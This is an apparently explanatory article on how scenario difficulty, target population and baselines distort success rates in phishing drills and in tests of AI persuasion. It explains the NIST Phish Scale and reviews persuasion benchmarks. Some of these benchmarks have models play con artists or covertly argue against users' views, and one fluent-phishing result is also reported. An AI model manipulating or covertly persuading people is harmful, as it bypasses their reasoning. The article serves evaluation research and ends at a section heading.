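# Controlling for scenario difficulty when measuring how persuasive AI systems are

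## Why a success rate means little without the difficulty of the attempt

Phishing is sending emails that pose as legitimate to get the recipient to do something useful to the sender, such as clicking a link to a fraudulent website or opening a harmful attachment. Many organisations prepare for it with simulated phishing campaigns, in which an employer sends its own staff a harmless imitation and records who clicks. Anyone who clicks usually lands on a short training page. The lure is the message together with its cover story, which can be almost anything that turns up in an inbox, from a shared document to a change in company policy.

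The usual result of a phishing campaign is a click rate. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as the number of people who clicked out of everyone who was sent the email. People who never opened the email therefore count as having resisted it, and there can be many of them. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 17 campaigns at a large US university, the overall click rate was 12.47%, but staff opened only about 35% of the emails in the campaigns that tracked opening. Some studies call the click rate the failure rate (the employee failed) and others the success rate (the attacker succeeded).

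In a typical test of AI persuasion, an evaluator asks a language model to change what somebody believes or does through a message or conversation, then counts successes or measures how far the belief moved. What counts as a success varies a good deal. Of the nine published tests that Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) reran in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, one scores the dollars that a simulated person donates to a model playing a con artist, another whether the simulated person says a codeword without noticing, and a third the change in a stated intention to eat less meat. Other researchers count real actions by real people. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the rate of signing real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. They found no evidence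 that effects on attitudes correlated with effects on behaviour, so success at changing one is a poor measure of success at changing the other.

Persuasion here means intentional influence on someone's beliefs or behaviour through communication. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or undermining the other person's reasoning, for example through deception. This usage follows the taxonomy in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion and deception, and is close to the one Google DeepMind's researchers adopt in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), though some authors use "persuasion" only for open argument. The target is the person whom the tested model tries to persuade, or a second model that plays a person. The baseline is the comparison condition, such as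 no message, a static text or a human persuader. A persuasion test needs a baseline for its score to be meaningful, because people also change their minds without any help from a chatbot. A phishing campaign hardly needs one, because people can't click a link in an email they never received.

"Difficult" has opposite meanings in phishing research and persuasion testing. In phishing research, a difficult email is one that recipients find hard to recognise as phishing, so more difficult emails get more clicks. The NIST Phish Scale, the rating method in Dawkins and Jacobs's manual, tries to rate this kind of difficulty. In a persuasion test, a difficult scenario is one in which the persuader rarely succeeds. An email that fools a third of the staff is therefore difficult in the first sense and easy in the second. Here, "detection difficulty" always means the first and "scenario difficulty" the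 second.

### The UC San Diego Health trial

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether anti-phishing training works, but it also provides the best evidence on how much the lure matters. The trial took place at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre whose staff range from doctors and nurses to accountants. Between January and October 2023, its security team ran eight monthly phishing campaigns with ten different emails, all from one vendor's template library. After cleaning, the data covered 19,789 active full-time employees.

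The security team randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of roughly 3,950 people for the whole study. Control group members who clicked the link in an email saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page, either static or interactive, with advice that was either generic or specific to that email. The team also randomly split every group into four tracks, which received the emails in different orders. Each employee got exactly one email per active month, and clicking its link counted as a failure. So when two tracks received different emails in the same month, the people in them differed only by chance.

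Some of the data cleaning affected the rates. The researchers dropped employees who never logged in to their office accounts during the study, since they could not have clicked, and removed clicks from Microsoft's automatic link scanner. They also excluded one month of data from each of two control cohorts because the mail system had quarantined nearly all of their test emails.

| Theme of the email | Recipients | Failure rate, all groups | Failure rate, control group |
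|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 4,931 | 1.82% | 1.62% |
| Compromised login account | 12,720 | 1.85% | 3.44% |
| Open enrolment for benefits | 14,691 | 7.62% | 9.02% |
| Shared document | 15,683 | 8.99% | 9.56% |
| Shared medical document | 18,438 | 9.20% | 9.89% |
| Document to sign | 23,526 | 9.63% | 11.06% |
| Building evacuation plan | 17,359 | 10.33% | 11.67% |
| Traffic ticket | 17,676 | 18.60% | 20.39% |
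| Dress code | 4,954 | 27.65% | 29.96% |
| Vacation and sick-leave policy | 17,923 | 30.80% | 31.02% |

(One track received the document-to-sign email twice, which is why it has more recipients than there were employees.)

The highest rate is about 17 times the lowest, a gap of 29 percentage points. The gap also appears in the untrained control group, where rates range from 1.62% to 31.02%, so training did not produce it. It also doesn't depend on the password email, which only one track received, because the login email went to 12,720 people and had almost the same overall rate.

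Emails on the same broad theme can also differ in difficulty. The open-enrolment email and the vacation-policy email both claimed to come from human resources and both concerned employee benefits, but the first fooled 7.62% of recipients and the second 30.80%. An evaluator who treated all "benefits" emails as equally hard would miss this fourfold difference in success rate. We can't tell from the trial why the rates differ so much, because the emails varied in wording and in what they asked of the reader as well as in subject.

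Training, which the trial was designed to measure, changed the failure rate far less. Averaged over the ten emails, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The statistical model, which accounted for the email, the month, the track and each person's earlier failures, gave an odds ratio of 0.905 (95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950), meaning that trained staff had about 9.5% lower odds of clicking than the control group. UC San Diego's news story, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, reports a 2% reduction in the likelihood of clicking. This is the difference in percentage points, rounded up, but it is easy to misread as a relative reduction.

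Click rates differed by 29 points between the two emails, while training lowered them by only 1.7 points, so a security department could mistake a change of email for a benefit of training. If it sent the vacation-policy email in spring and the password email in autumn, clicks would fall sharply, and it would probably credit the training it had bought. Ho and colleagues suspect that something similar explains why some earlier studies, which followed staff over time without a control group, reported much larger benefits.

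The lure also changed how well training seemed to work. On the login-account email, 3.44% of the control group clicked, against 0.97% to 1.27% of the trained groups, a cut of about two-thirds. On the vacation-policy email, the control group's rate of 31.02% was in the middle of the trained groups' range, 29.85% to 31.99%. Training would therefore have looked successful in a study that used only the first email and useless in one that used only the second. Giving everyone the same email makes the comparison fair only for that email.

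These results come from one employer in one sector, and clicks are a limited measure because some people who click would stop before typing in a password. The organisation's policies also prevent the researchers from sharing the raw data, so outsiders can't recheck the analysis. But a second data set shows a similar spread. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies under one European holding company through 2024, using 31 email templates. The templates' success rates ran from 0% to 36.0%, but those extremes are unreliable because they come from templates sent to only one or two of the 30 groups of staff. Among templates that reached at least ten groups, the range was 0.6% to 10.8%, still a factor of 18. Timing may explain some of that spread, because employee failures fell by half within six months as mandatory training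 went on, so a template sent late in the year would tend to succeed less often than the same template sent early.

### The same problem in tests of AI persuasion

Suppose two language models are equally skilled, and an evaluator gives the first the password theme and the second the vacation-policy theme. If recipients responded as they did at UC San Diego Health, the second model would score 17 times as high. A weak model with an easy theme may also look more dangerous than a strong model with a hard one. Few evaluators would make such a crude comparison within a single study, but readers often do so when they compare percentages from different laboratories' tests.

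Gaps of this size do occur between AI tests. *A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) compared a new persuasion benchmark of the same name with three older ones. The model DeepSeek wrote all the persuasive messages. In one set of runs, it used the same simple method on every benchmark, while another model, Qwen, played the targets and judged the outcome. DeepSeek succeeded in 85.19% of cases on the older benchmark INSPIRED and in 4.90% on *A Thousand Faces*, again a factor of about 17. Scenario difficulty can't account for the whole gap, because each benchmark kept its own instructions for the simulated target and its own rule for success, and the new one counts a success only when the target explicitly accepts with no condition left unmet. Still, anyone who saw only the two percentages would assume they came from two very different persuaders.

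To compare scores across models or studies, an evaluator has to hold the scenario, the people and the baseline fixed, or adjust for them statistically.

The scenario includes the topic, what the model asks of the target, and the setting in which it asks. *MA²P* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating AI agents for persuasion, reports baseline success rates by topic for five underlying models. All five succeeded at least half the time on career, lifestyle and charity, and none succeeded more than 40% of the time on welfare or innovation. The paper warns that such rates may reflect how easily the simulated target gives way and which scenarios are in the data set, as well as the persuader's ability. Setting can matter even more than topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots.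 One argued covertly against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, and after eight weeks it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments, which put people in the second situation, probably overstate the danger to democracies. Even if that conclusion is wrong, a chatbot's persuasiveness can't be stated without specifying the setting.

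A success rate depends partly on who is targeted, because some people are persistently easier to persuade than others. In Hydari and colleagues' university data, employees who had clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next one 20.04% of the time, compared with 9.25% for those who had not. The researchers attribute roughly 85–90% of this repeat clicking to lasting differences between employees rather than to the earlier click itself. That share depends on their most conservative estimate of the earlier click's effect, 1.4 percentage points out of an uncorrected 11.6. Their preferred estimate, 7.1 points, would lower the share to about two-fifths. On either estimate, a department with many click-prone staff will make any sender look skilled. Akbulut and colleagues also found significant differences between countries when they ran their manipulation tests in the UK, the US and India.

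Success rates also vary with the model that simulates the people being persuaded. On the *A Thousand Faces* benchmark, with the same personas and the same simple method, DeepSeek's success rate was 4.90% when Qwen played the targets, 19.53% when DeepSeek played them and 25.23% when GPT-5 nano did. The model that played the target also served as the judge, so some of this fivefold range may come from differences in how strictly the models judged.

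A single experiment can give two quite different headline numbers, depending on the baseline. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tried to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. It raised giving by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, which was 14.7 points more than professional canvassers did with the same task. Static text is not a neutral baseline either. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, the control group read information cards that favoured one option over the other, so the reported effects are differences between talking to an AI model and reading slanted text.

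## Rating a phishing email with the NIST Phish Scale

With the NIST Phish Scale, someone rates in advance how hard a phishing email is to recognise, based on its visible features and what they know about the people who will receive it. A security department could instead infer the difficulty from click rates, but using that difficulty to explain the same click rates would be circular.

Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019) proposed the method in *A Phish Scale* after talking to security chiefs who had to justify their training budgets when click rates stayed high or varied. NIST (2020) announced a journal version, and the 2023 manual by Dawkins and Jacobs sets out the current procedure. The rater counts the cues in the email, scores how well its cover story fits the recipients, and looks up the two results in a table that rates the email as least, moderately or very difficult to detect. More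 difficult emails should get more clicks.

### Counting the cues

A cue is an observable feature of a message that may reveal it as phishing. Dawkins and Jacobs list 23 of them.

| Type of cue | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 2 | Spelling and grammar mistakes, inconsistencies |
| Technical indicators | 4 | Sender's name that doesn't match the address, link text that hides the real destination |
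| Visual presentation | 4 | Missing or imitated logos, unprofessional layout |
| Language and content | 7 | Urgency, threats, generic greeting, request for sensitive information |
| Common tactics | 6 | Offer that is too good to be true, imitation of a business process |

The rater counts every instance of most cues, so three spelling mistakes and two grammatical ones make five cues, and each hidden link adds another. A single feature can also count twice. A link that shows a misspelt web address and leads somewhere else counts as both a spelling irregularity and a hidden link. But nine of the 27 questions on the manual's worksheet take only a yes or a no, so an unprofessional layout, for example, adds one cue however bad it is.

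An email with 1 to 8 cues is rated "few", one with 9 to 14 is rated "some", and one with 15 or more is rated "many". More cues make a phishing email easier to detect, because the recipient has more chances to notice that something is wrong.

Two careful raters can still reach different totals. For example, the manual's table of criteria lists a "potentially dangerous" attachment, but its appendix includes any attachment, even an image.

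### Scoring premise alignment

Premise alignment is how well the email's cover story fits the work and expectations of the people who receive it. The rater has to know those people's jobs and workplace, and gives each of five elements a score of 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, where 0 means that the element doesn't apply at all and 8 that it applies extremely well:

1. The email imitates a workplace process or practice.
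2. It is relevant to the recipients' jobs.
3. It fits other current situations or events, inside or outside the workplace.
4. It makes recipients worry about what will happen if they don't click.
5. The recipients have had training, warnings or other exposure that would help them to spot it.

The fifth element works in the opposite direction from the others, since a well-warned recipient is harder to fool. The rater therefore subtracts it:

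alignment = element 1 + element 2 + element 3 + element 4 − element 5

Scores range from −8 to 32. A score of 10 or below means weak alignment, 11 to 17 means medium, and 18 or above means strong. Strong alignment makes an email harder to detect.

*The NIST Phish Scale*, a set of slides by Dawkins and Jacobs for people who run campaigns, works through an example. The email scores 8, 4, 6 and 2 on the first four elements, for a total of 20. Subtracting its score of 4 on training gives an alignment of 16, which is medium.

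That example is one step below the strong band. Every element has an even score, so the total is always even and the medium band contains only 12, 14 and 16. If a second rater gave the same email a 6 for job relevance instead of a 4, the total would be 18 and the alignment strong.

### From two scores to a rating

| | Weak alignment | Medium alignment | Strong alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cues | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
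| Some cues | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
| Many cues | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

Steves and colleagues deliberately weighted the table towards harder ratings. Earlier NIST research had convinced them that context influences people more than cues do, so an email with strong alignment never rates below moderately difficult, however many cues it contains. They also avoided the label "easy", because almost any cover story will fit a few recipients. One cell, for some cues and weak alignment, gives a range instead of a single rating.

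In one phishing exercise, NIST sent an email about possibly compromised security tokens (the devices that generate login codes) to its entire staff of 5,024. The researchers counted two errors, three technical indicators, one missing logo, five cues in the language and content, and one common tactic. The total of 12 cues put the email in the "some" category. One of the 12 was the "generic greeting" cue, although the email contained the recipient's name. That cue covers emails that lack either a greeting or personalisation, so the raters presumably counted it because the greeting was missing.

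The 2019 paper rated the alignment as medium, because about 43% of the staff had no security token and many of the others would have expected NIST, not an outside company, to handle a replacement. It based this rating on short verbal definitions, since it did not yet have the five-element score. An email with "some" cues and medium alignment is rated moderately difficult. Of the people who received the email, 439 (8.7%) clicked the link, which led to a page that asked for login details, and 107 (2.1%) entered data there.

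This rating depended almost entirely on the alignment judgement. With medium alignment, any count of 9 or more cues gives "moderately difficult", so the researchers would have reached the same rating if they had counted three fewer cues or ten more. If they had judged the alignment strong, the same 12 cues would have given "very difficult".

### The seven original exercises

Steves and colleagues applied the scale to seven exercises at NIST. Two went to all staff, and five went to one unit of about 70 people that handles finances and programme support.

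| Theme of the email | Recipients | Cues | Alignment | Rating | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety notice from the director | 64 or 73 | 7 | Strong | Very difficult | 49.3% |
| Web-browsing violation | 64 or 73 | 14 | Strong | Very difficult | 43.8% |
| Unpaid invoice | 73 | 8 | Strong | Very difficult | 20.5% |
| New voicemail | 69 | 11 | Medium | Moderately difficult | 11.6% |
| Valentine's card | 4,977 | 13 | Weak | Moderately to least difficult | 11.0% |
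| Order confirmation | 66 | 18 | Medium | Moderately difficult | 9.1% |
| Security token | 5,024 | 12 | Medium | Moderately difficult | 8.7% |

(The 2019 paper uses "high" and "low" for what the manual later called strong and weak alignment.)

The paper's figures for the top two rows are inconsistent. It lists 64 recipients for the safety notice but reports the clicks as 39 out of 73, which is 53.4%, not the printed 49.3%. It lists 73 recipients for the browsing violation but reports 28 clicks out of 64, which does match the printed 43.8%. Most likely, the two group sizes were swapped and 39 is a misprint for 36, because 36 out of 73 is 49.3% and no whole number of clicks out of 64 gives that percentage. NIST's later slides also repeat both percentages. Either way, these two emails had by far the highest click rates of the seven.

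Every email the scale rated very difficult got more clicks than every email with a lower rating. This wasn't an independent test, though, because the researchers used the click rates to set the boundaries between cue bands. They acknowledge this, and expected the boundaries to move as more data came in.

The choice of bands mattered most for the browsing-violation email, which had 14 cues, the upper limit for "some". If "many" had started at 14 instead of 15, that email would have been rated only moderately difficult, even though its click rate was 43.8%. Otherwise, these data provide little evidence about where the boundaries belong. "Few" could have ended at any number up to 10 without changing the rating of a strong- or medium-alignment email.

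The researchers also judged the alignment themselves, with advice from the people who ran the campaigns, when three of the click rates had already been published. Knowing how many people clicked could have influenced their judgments, for example by making it easier to see why an invoice fits a finance unit.

The ratings fit the click rates just as well without the cue counts. The three emails with strong alignment have the three highest click rates, and the other four are all within 3 points of one another. Among the strong-alignment emails, the one with 14 cues had more than twice the click rate of the one with 8. Among the medium-alignment emails, the one with 18 cues had a slightly higher click rate than the one with 12. So the seven exercises offer some support for premise alignment but none for counting cues.

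Even the support for alignment is weaker than it looks, because most of the groups were small. The invoice email got 15 clicks from 73 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 31% for the true click rate. The interval for the voicemail email is 6% to 21%, so the two emails could easily have been equally hard. None of the seven emails was rated simply "least difficult", so the bottom of the scale was not tested.

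### A test on 12,511 employees

In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) report a far larger test at a US financial technology firm. Earlier field trials of training, including the one at UC San Diego Health, had not rated their emails on any standard scale. Rozema and Davis randomly assigned employees to lecture-style training, to lectures plus interactive exercises, or to a small control group trained only after the study. Over the following months, each of the 12,511 people who completed the study received one simulated phishing email. The researchers also assigned the email templates at random, so the people who got hard emails differed only by chance from those who got easy ones.

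They used 19 templates from a vendor's library. Two members of the firm's IT security staff rated each template independently, using the 2023 manual, and brought in a third when they couldn't agree.

| Difficulty | Emails sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5,721 | 7.0% |
| Medium | 2,279 | 8.7% |
| Hard | 4,511 | 15.0% |

Hard emails got twice as many clicks as easy ones (p < 0.001). Training had no detectable overall effect on clicking (p = 0.450). But difficulty explained only 0.7% of the variance in who clicked, and a reader who sees only that number may conclude that difficulty hardly matters.

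The two results are compatible because clicking is a rare yes-or-no event, and the variance to be explained is between individuals, most of whom didn't click. Knowing that somebody got a hard email raises their estimated chance of clicking from about 10% to 15%, but 85 out of 100 such people still don't click, and we can't tell from the rating which 15 will. Suppose half of a workforce got an email that nobody clicked and the other half got one that 20% clicked. A security department would consider that difference enormous, but which email people got would explain only 11% of the variance in clicking.

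The Phish Scale is almost useless for predicting what a particular employee will do, judging by the share of variance it explains, which is the right measure for that purpose. Click rates are the right measure for a department that wants to know why one campaign got twice as many clicks as another.

The published share of 0.7% is also lower than the roughly 1.5% calculated from these three click rates and the numbers of emails sent. This may be because the rates are averages over the three training groups, giving the 462 untrained employees the same weight as each group of 6,000. In the fitted model, the gap between hard and easy emails was 9 to 10 percentage points smaller among trained staff than among untrained staff. If the rates were averaged this way, the gap for most employees was narrower than the 8 points in the table. The estimate for untrained employees is also uncertain, because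 perhaps 170 of them received a hard email.

#### The ratings in the appendix

It is hard to accept Rozema and Davis's description of their study as the first large-scale validation of the scale, because the difficulty labels in their appendix do not follow from the cue counts and alignment scores. The appendix lists all three for each of 18 templates (one fewer than the text mentions). Of the five templates with exactly 16 cues and high alignment, two are labeled "easy", two "medium" and one "hard".

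Applying the manual's table to the published scores gives quite different ratings:

| Label in the study | Templates | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult | Least difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 7 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

The "easy" group includes the only two templates that would rate as very difficult under the manual, and the "hard" group includes the only two that would rate as least difficult. Every template on the list has at least 13 cues, and two of the seven hard ones have low alignment, although the paper describes the hard group as having few cues and high alignment.

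The appendix may contain mistakes, or the security staff may have relied on their general sense of which emails would fool people, with the scale as a loose guide. If they relied on their own judgment, the study shows that experienced staff can predict which emails will get more clicks, but it doesn't show that counting cues and scoring alignment can predict this.

The appendix doesn't give click rates for individual templates, so it can't show how much emails with the same rating differ. In the original exercises, click rates for the three emails rated very difficult ranged from 20.5% to 49.3%. If two campaigns are compared using emails with equal ratings, one could therefore still get more than twice the click rate of the other.

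A rating also doesn't come with an expected click rate. In 2019 Steves and colleagues suggested that very difficult emails might get clicks from more than 20% of recipients, moderately difficult ones from about 9% to 20%, and least difficult ones from less than 9%. The security-token email, at 8.7%, fell just below the moderate range. At the financial technology firm, the "hard" emails got 15.0% and the "medium" ones 8.7%, which put each group one category lower than its label. The 2023 manual leaves the ranges out. At best, then, a rating can be used to predict which of two emails will get more clicks from the same people, but not how many more.

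Dawkins and Jacobs suggest that an unexpected result, such as a high click rate on an email rated least difficult, may mean that staff need more training. It may also mean that the rater misjudged the email's difficulty, and one can't tell which from the click rate alone.

### Cues that all count the same

The scale gives a barely visible typo the same weight as an obviously false sender's address. Steves and colleagues acknowledged that some cues are easier to notice and expected to add weights later, but the 2023 manual still has none. The cue count also grows with the amount of material in the email. The order-confirmation email reached 18 cues partly because it hid the destinations of six links, although a person who overlooks the first hidden link may well overlook the rest.

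A more basic problem is that some cues attract people instead of warning them. The manual's definition of a cue covers both kinds, but every cue counts towards rating the email as easier to detect. Threats are the clearest example. The browsing-violation email mentioned possible disciplinary action, and the researchers thought fear of losing a job might explain its very high click rate. Yet three of the 14 cues they counted in it were threats. A fourth threat would have moved the email into the "many" band and lowered its rating to moderately difficult, even if that threat had frightened more people into clicking.

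The alignment score now has an element for such fears, so a threat raises both the cue count, which makes an email rate as easier to detect, and the alignment score, which makes it rate as harder. Imitating a business process also raises both, by one cue and up to 8 points of alignment.

NIST is now testing cues directly. A poster by Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) describes a campaign that tried 26 cues on more than 50,000 Walmart employees, of whom 7.22% clicked and 16.81% reported the email. Nearly 3,000 of them filled in a survey, and the preliminary results suggest that clicking did not differ between the five types of cue. If that holds up, weighting cues by type would help little. It would still be unclear whether individual cues within a type differ, or whether emails with more cues are easier to spot, which is the assumption behind the counting method.

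This work has not yet produced a revised scale. NIST's *Phishing* page, updated in July 2026, still lists the 2023 manual as the guide to the method. Academic users can get the scale for free under a research licence, but companies need a commercial licence.

Rozema and Davis point out that generative AI now produces fluent, targeted phishing emails, and cite research in which such emails worked about as well as those written by human experts. Fluent writing removes some of the cues the scale counts, such as spelling and grammar mistakes. If most emails end up with 8 cues or fewer, most ratings will come from the top row of the rating table. Ratings in that row depend entirely on alignment, with weak alignment rated moderately difficult and everything else very difficult, so the cue count would do little to distinguish emails. An email with no cues doesn't fit any band, because the "few"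 band starts at one.

### Judgement in scoring alignment

Alignment therefore matters most, and raters also find it the hardest part. Dawkins and Jacobs, in *How to Scale a Phish* (2023), asked people who run phishing training at five organisations to apply the manual to one of their own exercises. Four of the five thought the scale useful or very useful, but 40% found the alignment items difficult or very difficult to apply. One participant wanted a clearer distinction between the first two elements, imitating a workplace process and relevance to the job. Another saw little difference between the first three. Five participants are too few to estimate how common these problems are, but a rater who can't separate the elements may score the same quality two or three times, and each extra point moves the email towards "strong".

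It would help to know how often two trained raters agree on a Phish Scale rating. Rozema and Davis explain how their raters settled disagreements but not how many there were. Sorting emails by theme is easier to do consistently. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* covers 95 simulated campaigns at six institutions. Raters sorted the campaigns into office, personal and IT themes with a Cohen's kappa of 0.746, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

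But theme predicts clicks poorly. The median click rate was 12.2% for office emails and 18.6% for IT emails, but the middle half of the office campaigns ranged from 7.2% to 20.7%, so at least a quarter of them had a higher click rate than the median IT campaign. Rating emails by theme instead of with the Phish Scale would be more consistent, but it would not account for who the recipients are.

That allowance is the scale's main attraction, and it means that each rating applies to an email for a particular audience. In their slides, Dawkins and Jacobs give an email that rates moderately difficult for a whole organisation, very difficult for a job family whose work it concerns, and least difficult for one whose work it doesn't. A single rating for a large mixed workforce hides these differences. If the mix of job families changes between two campaigns, the click rate can change even though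 the email and its organisation-wide rating stay the same.

Ratings also go out of date. The third element depends on what is happening when the email arrives, so an email with a seasonal cover story loses alignment once the season is over. The fifth depends on how much training the recipients have had, so adjusting for the rating can hide the effect of training. For example, an email with some cues and an alignment of 20 is very difficult. If the company then trains its staff thoroughly and the training score rises from 0 to 8, the alignment falls to 12 and the same email becomes moderately difficult. If fewer people click it the second time, an evaluator who adjusts for the rating would attribute the fall to an easier email, when the training may have caused it. To measure the effect of training, an evaluator should leave the fifth element out of the adjustment or fix it at its value before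 the training began.

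## Setting the difficulty of persuasion scenarios

A phishing drill measures how well people recognise a phishing email that the evaluator supplies. The Phish Scale counts the cues in the email because they affect how easy it is to recognise. In a test of AI persuasion, the tested model writes the message and the evaluator measures how well it does this, so cues in the text are the model's own mistakes rather than part of the scenario's difficulty.

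Suppose two models get identical instructions for a simulated phishing email. The first writes one with 3 cues, and 20% of recipients click. The second writes one with 16 cues, and 10% click. Adjusting for the number of cues estimates how the models would compare if they had made the same number of mistakes. The adjustment may well remove the gap, but the first model probably did better partly because it made fewer mistakes.

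The evaluator should therefore hold the task brief constant and not adjust for features of the text the model writes. The brief is everything the evaluator decides before the model writes, including the goal, topic, target, supplied facts, channel and length. Statisticians make the same distinction between variables set before a treatment and variables the treatment changes. Adjusting for the first kind makes a comparison fairer, but adjusting for the second removes part of the effect and can add bias. For example, if an evaluator compares only error-free emails, the few from a careless model may be unusual in other ways, such as being very short, and so be a poor match for those from a careful model.

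| Set in the brief | Produced by the model or the conversation |
|---|---|
| Topic, goal and side to argue | Arguments, facts and mistakes |
| Who the target is, and what the model knows about them | How the model uses that knowledge |
| Maximum length | Length of the message |
| Minimum and maximum number of turns | When the conversation ends |

Adjusting for features of the conversation text, such as the number of factual claims, can remove a large part of the differences in persuasiveness that a study set out to measure. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Conditions differed in the model, its training and its instructions. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation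 in persuasive effect between conditions, and 75% among models that their developers had trained for release.

Some variables that look like features of the scenario, such as the number of turns, are results of the conversation. Participants in that experiment could leave after two turns or continue for up to ten, and they averaged seven, so a model that bored people would have had shorter conversations. In MakeMePay, a test in which the model plays a con artist, the conversation ends at the first donation, so a short conversation may mean quick success. In both cases, the evaluator should state the limits in the brief and not adjust for the number of turns used.

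Length raises a similar issue. In one of the tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues reran, models try to make a text more persuasive, and an automatic scorer judges the result. The scorer had learned from people's judgements of persuasiveness, which partly follow length, so the researchers also ranked the models with the effect of length removed. The two rankings were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.93. Removing the effect of length is a sensible check on the scorer, but using the adjusted score as the main one would penalise a model for correctly judging how much to write. A length limit in the brief avoids this problem.

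### Fixing the cover story or letting the model choose it

A brief can prescribe the cover story or let the model come up with its own. Either way, the test measures how well the model carries out the story. If the model comes up with the story, the test also measures how good its ideas are.

Let p(m, t) be the success rate of model m on theme t, and q(m, t) the share of its messages in which the model chooses that theme. Then:

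fixed score = average of p(m, t) over all the themes

free score = sum over the themes of q(m, t) × p(m, t)

Suppose one theme works 30% of the time and another works 2% of the time, which is close to the highest and lowest rates at UC San Diego Health. Suppose also that two models write equally well. If the evaluator assigns each theme half the time, both models score 16%. If the models choose the themes, a model that picks the stronger theme 90% of the time scores 27.2%, while a model that picks at random scores 16%. Since the models write equally well, this difference comes entirely from their choice of theme.

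Both scores are useful. The free score is closer to what somebody with no plan of their own would get out of the model, while the fixed score shows what the model adds for somebody who already has one. An evaluator who lets the model choose the theme shouldn't adjust for theme afterwards, because the adjustment would take away the credit for choosing well. A model that chooses well would also rarely pick the weaker theme, so the estimate for that theme would rest on only a few messages.

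The same choice arises outside phishing. In one of the tests in Dementaviciute and colleagues' comparison, a model recommends one of two arguments and explains why. In the original version, the models chose which argument to recommend, and the test's designers dropped the items on which the models disagreed. Dementaviciute and colleagues instead told every model which argument to defend. This keeps every item in the comparison, but the test no longer measures whether a model can identify the argument that is easier to defend.

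Prescribing a strategy can also change which model looks more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave four models either a plain instruction to persuade or an instruction to rely on information. With the plain instruction, GPT-4.1 came second, raising the share of participants on its side by 17.1 percentage points. With the information instruction, it came last at 12.7 points, while the other three models did slightly better. A ranking under one prescribed strategy may therefore not hold when the models are free to choose their own. It also makes sense to give every model several wordings of each brief, so that the result doesn't depend on one model responding poorly to a particular phrase.

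### Starting belief and headroom

People who already agree with a claim have little room to move further up the rating scale. Participants in the 707-issue experiment rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 points, but 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The same model will therefore have a larger measured effect in a study that recruits more opponents.

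The distance that a belief can still move in the intended direction is its headroom. One of the nine tests in Dementaviciute and colleagues' comparison allows for it by dividing each change by the largest possible change in the same direction. For a model that argues in favour of a claim:

if agreement rose: score = (after − before) / (top of scale − before)

if agreement fell: score = (after − before) / (before − bottom of scale)

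The score runs from −1 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who goes from 20 to 36 has moved 16 of a possible 80 points, which gives a score of 0.20. Someone who goes from 80 to 84 has moved only 4 points, but this also gives 0.20 because only 20 were possible.

This assumes that two people are equally persuaded if they cover the same share of the distance they have left to move. The assumption roughly fits the result above. The 15.2-point effect is about 1.6 times the 9.4-point effect, so both groups would have covered about the same share if, say, the average participant started with 45 points left to move and the average opponent with 73.

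The formula works badly near the end of the scale. It is undefined for anyone who starts at the top, and it makes random variation look like persuasion. Suppose people start at 95 and their second answer is equally likely to be 97 or 93. An answer of 97 scores 2/5, or +0.40, and an answer of 93 scores −2/95, or −0.02. The average is about +0.19, even though nobody was persuaded. Dividing the whole group's average change by its average headroom gives the correct answer, zero. An evaluator can also exclude people who start within a few points of the end, if the rule is set before the test, and should report the raw change either way.

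Another solution is to choose which side the model argues for based on each person's initial view. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes an experiment in which people rated their agreement from 1 to 10. The model tried to raise ratings of 5 or below and lower ratings of 6 or above, so everyone had room to move between 5 and 9 points in the intended direction. However, people who first give an extreme answer tend to give a slightly milder one the second time, even without persuasion. This design counts those changes as persuasion, and even a one-point shift counts as a success. The success rates are therefore probably too high, and measuring by how much would require a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Chen and colleagues also argued against each participant's initial view in their second experiment, but they included a placebo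 group for comparison.

### How much the topic matters

Two large experiments on people average over topics, so their headline results don't show how much the topic matters.

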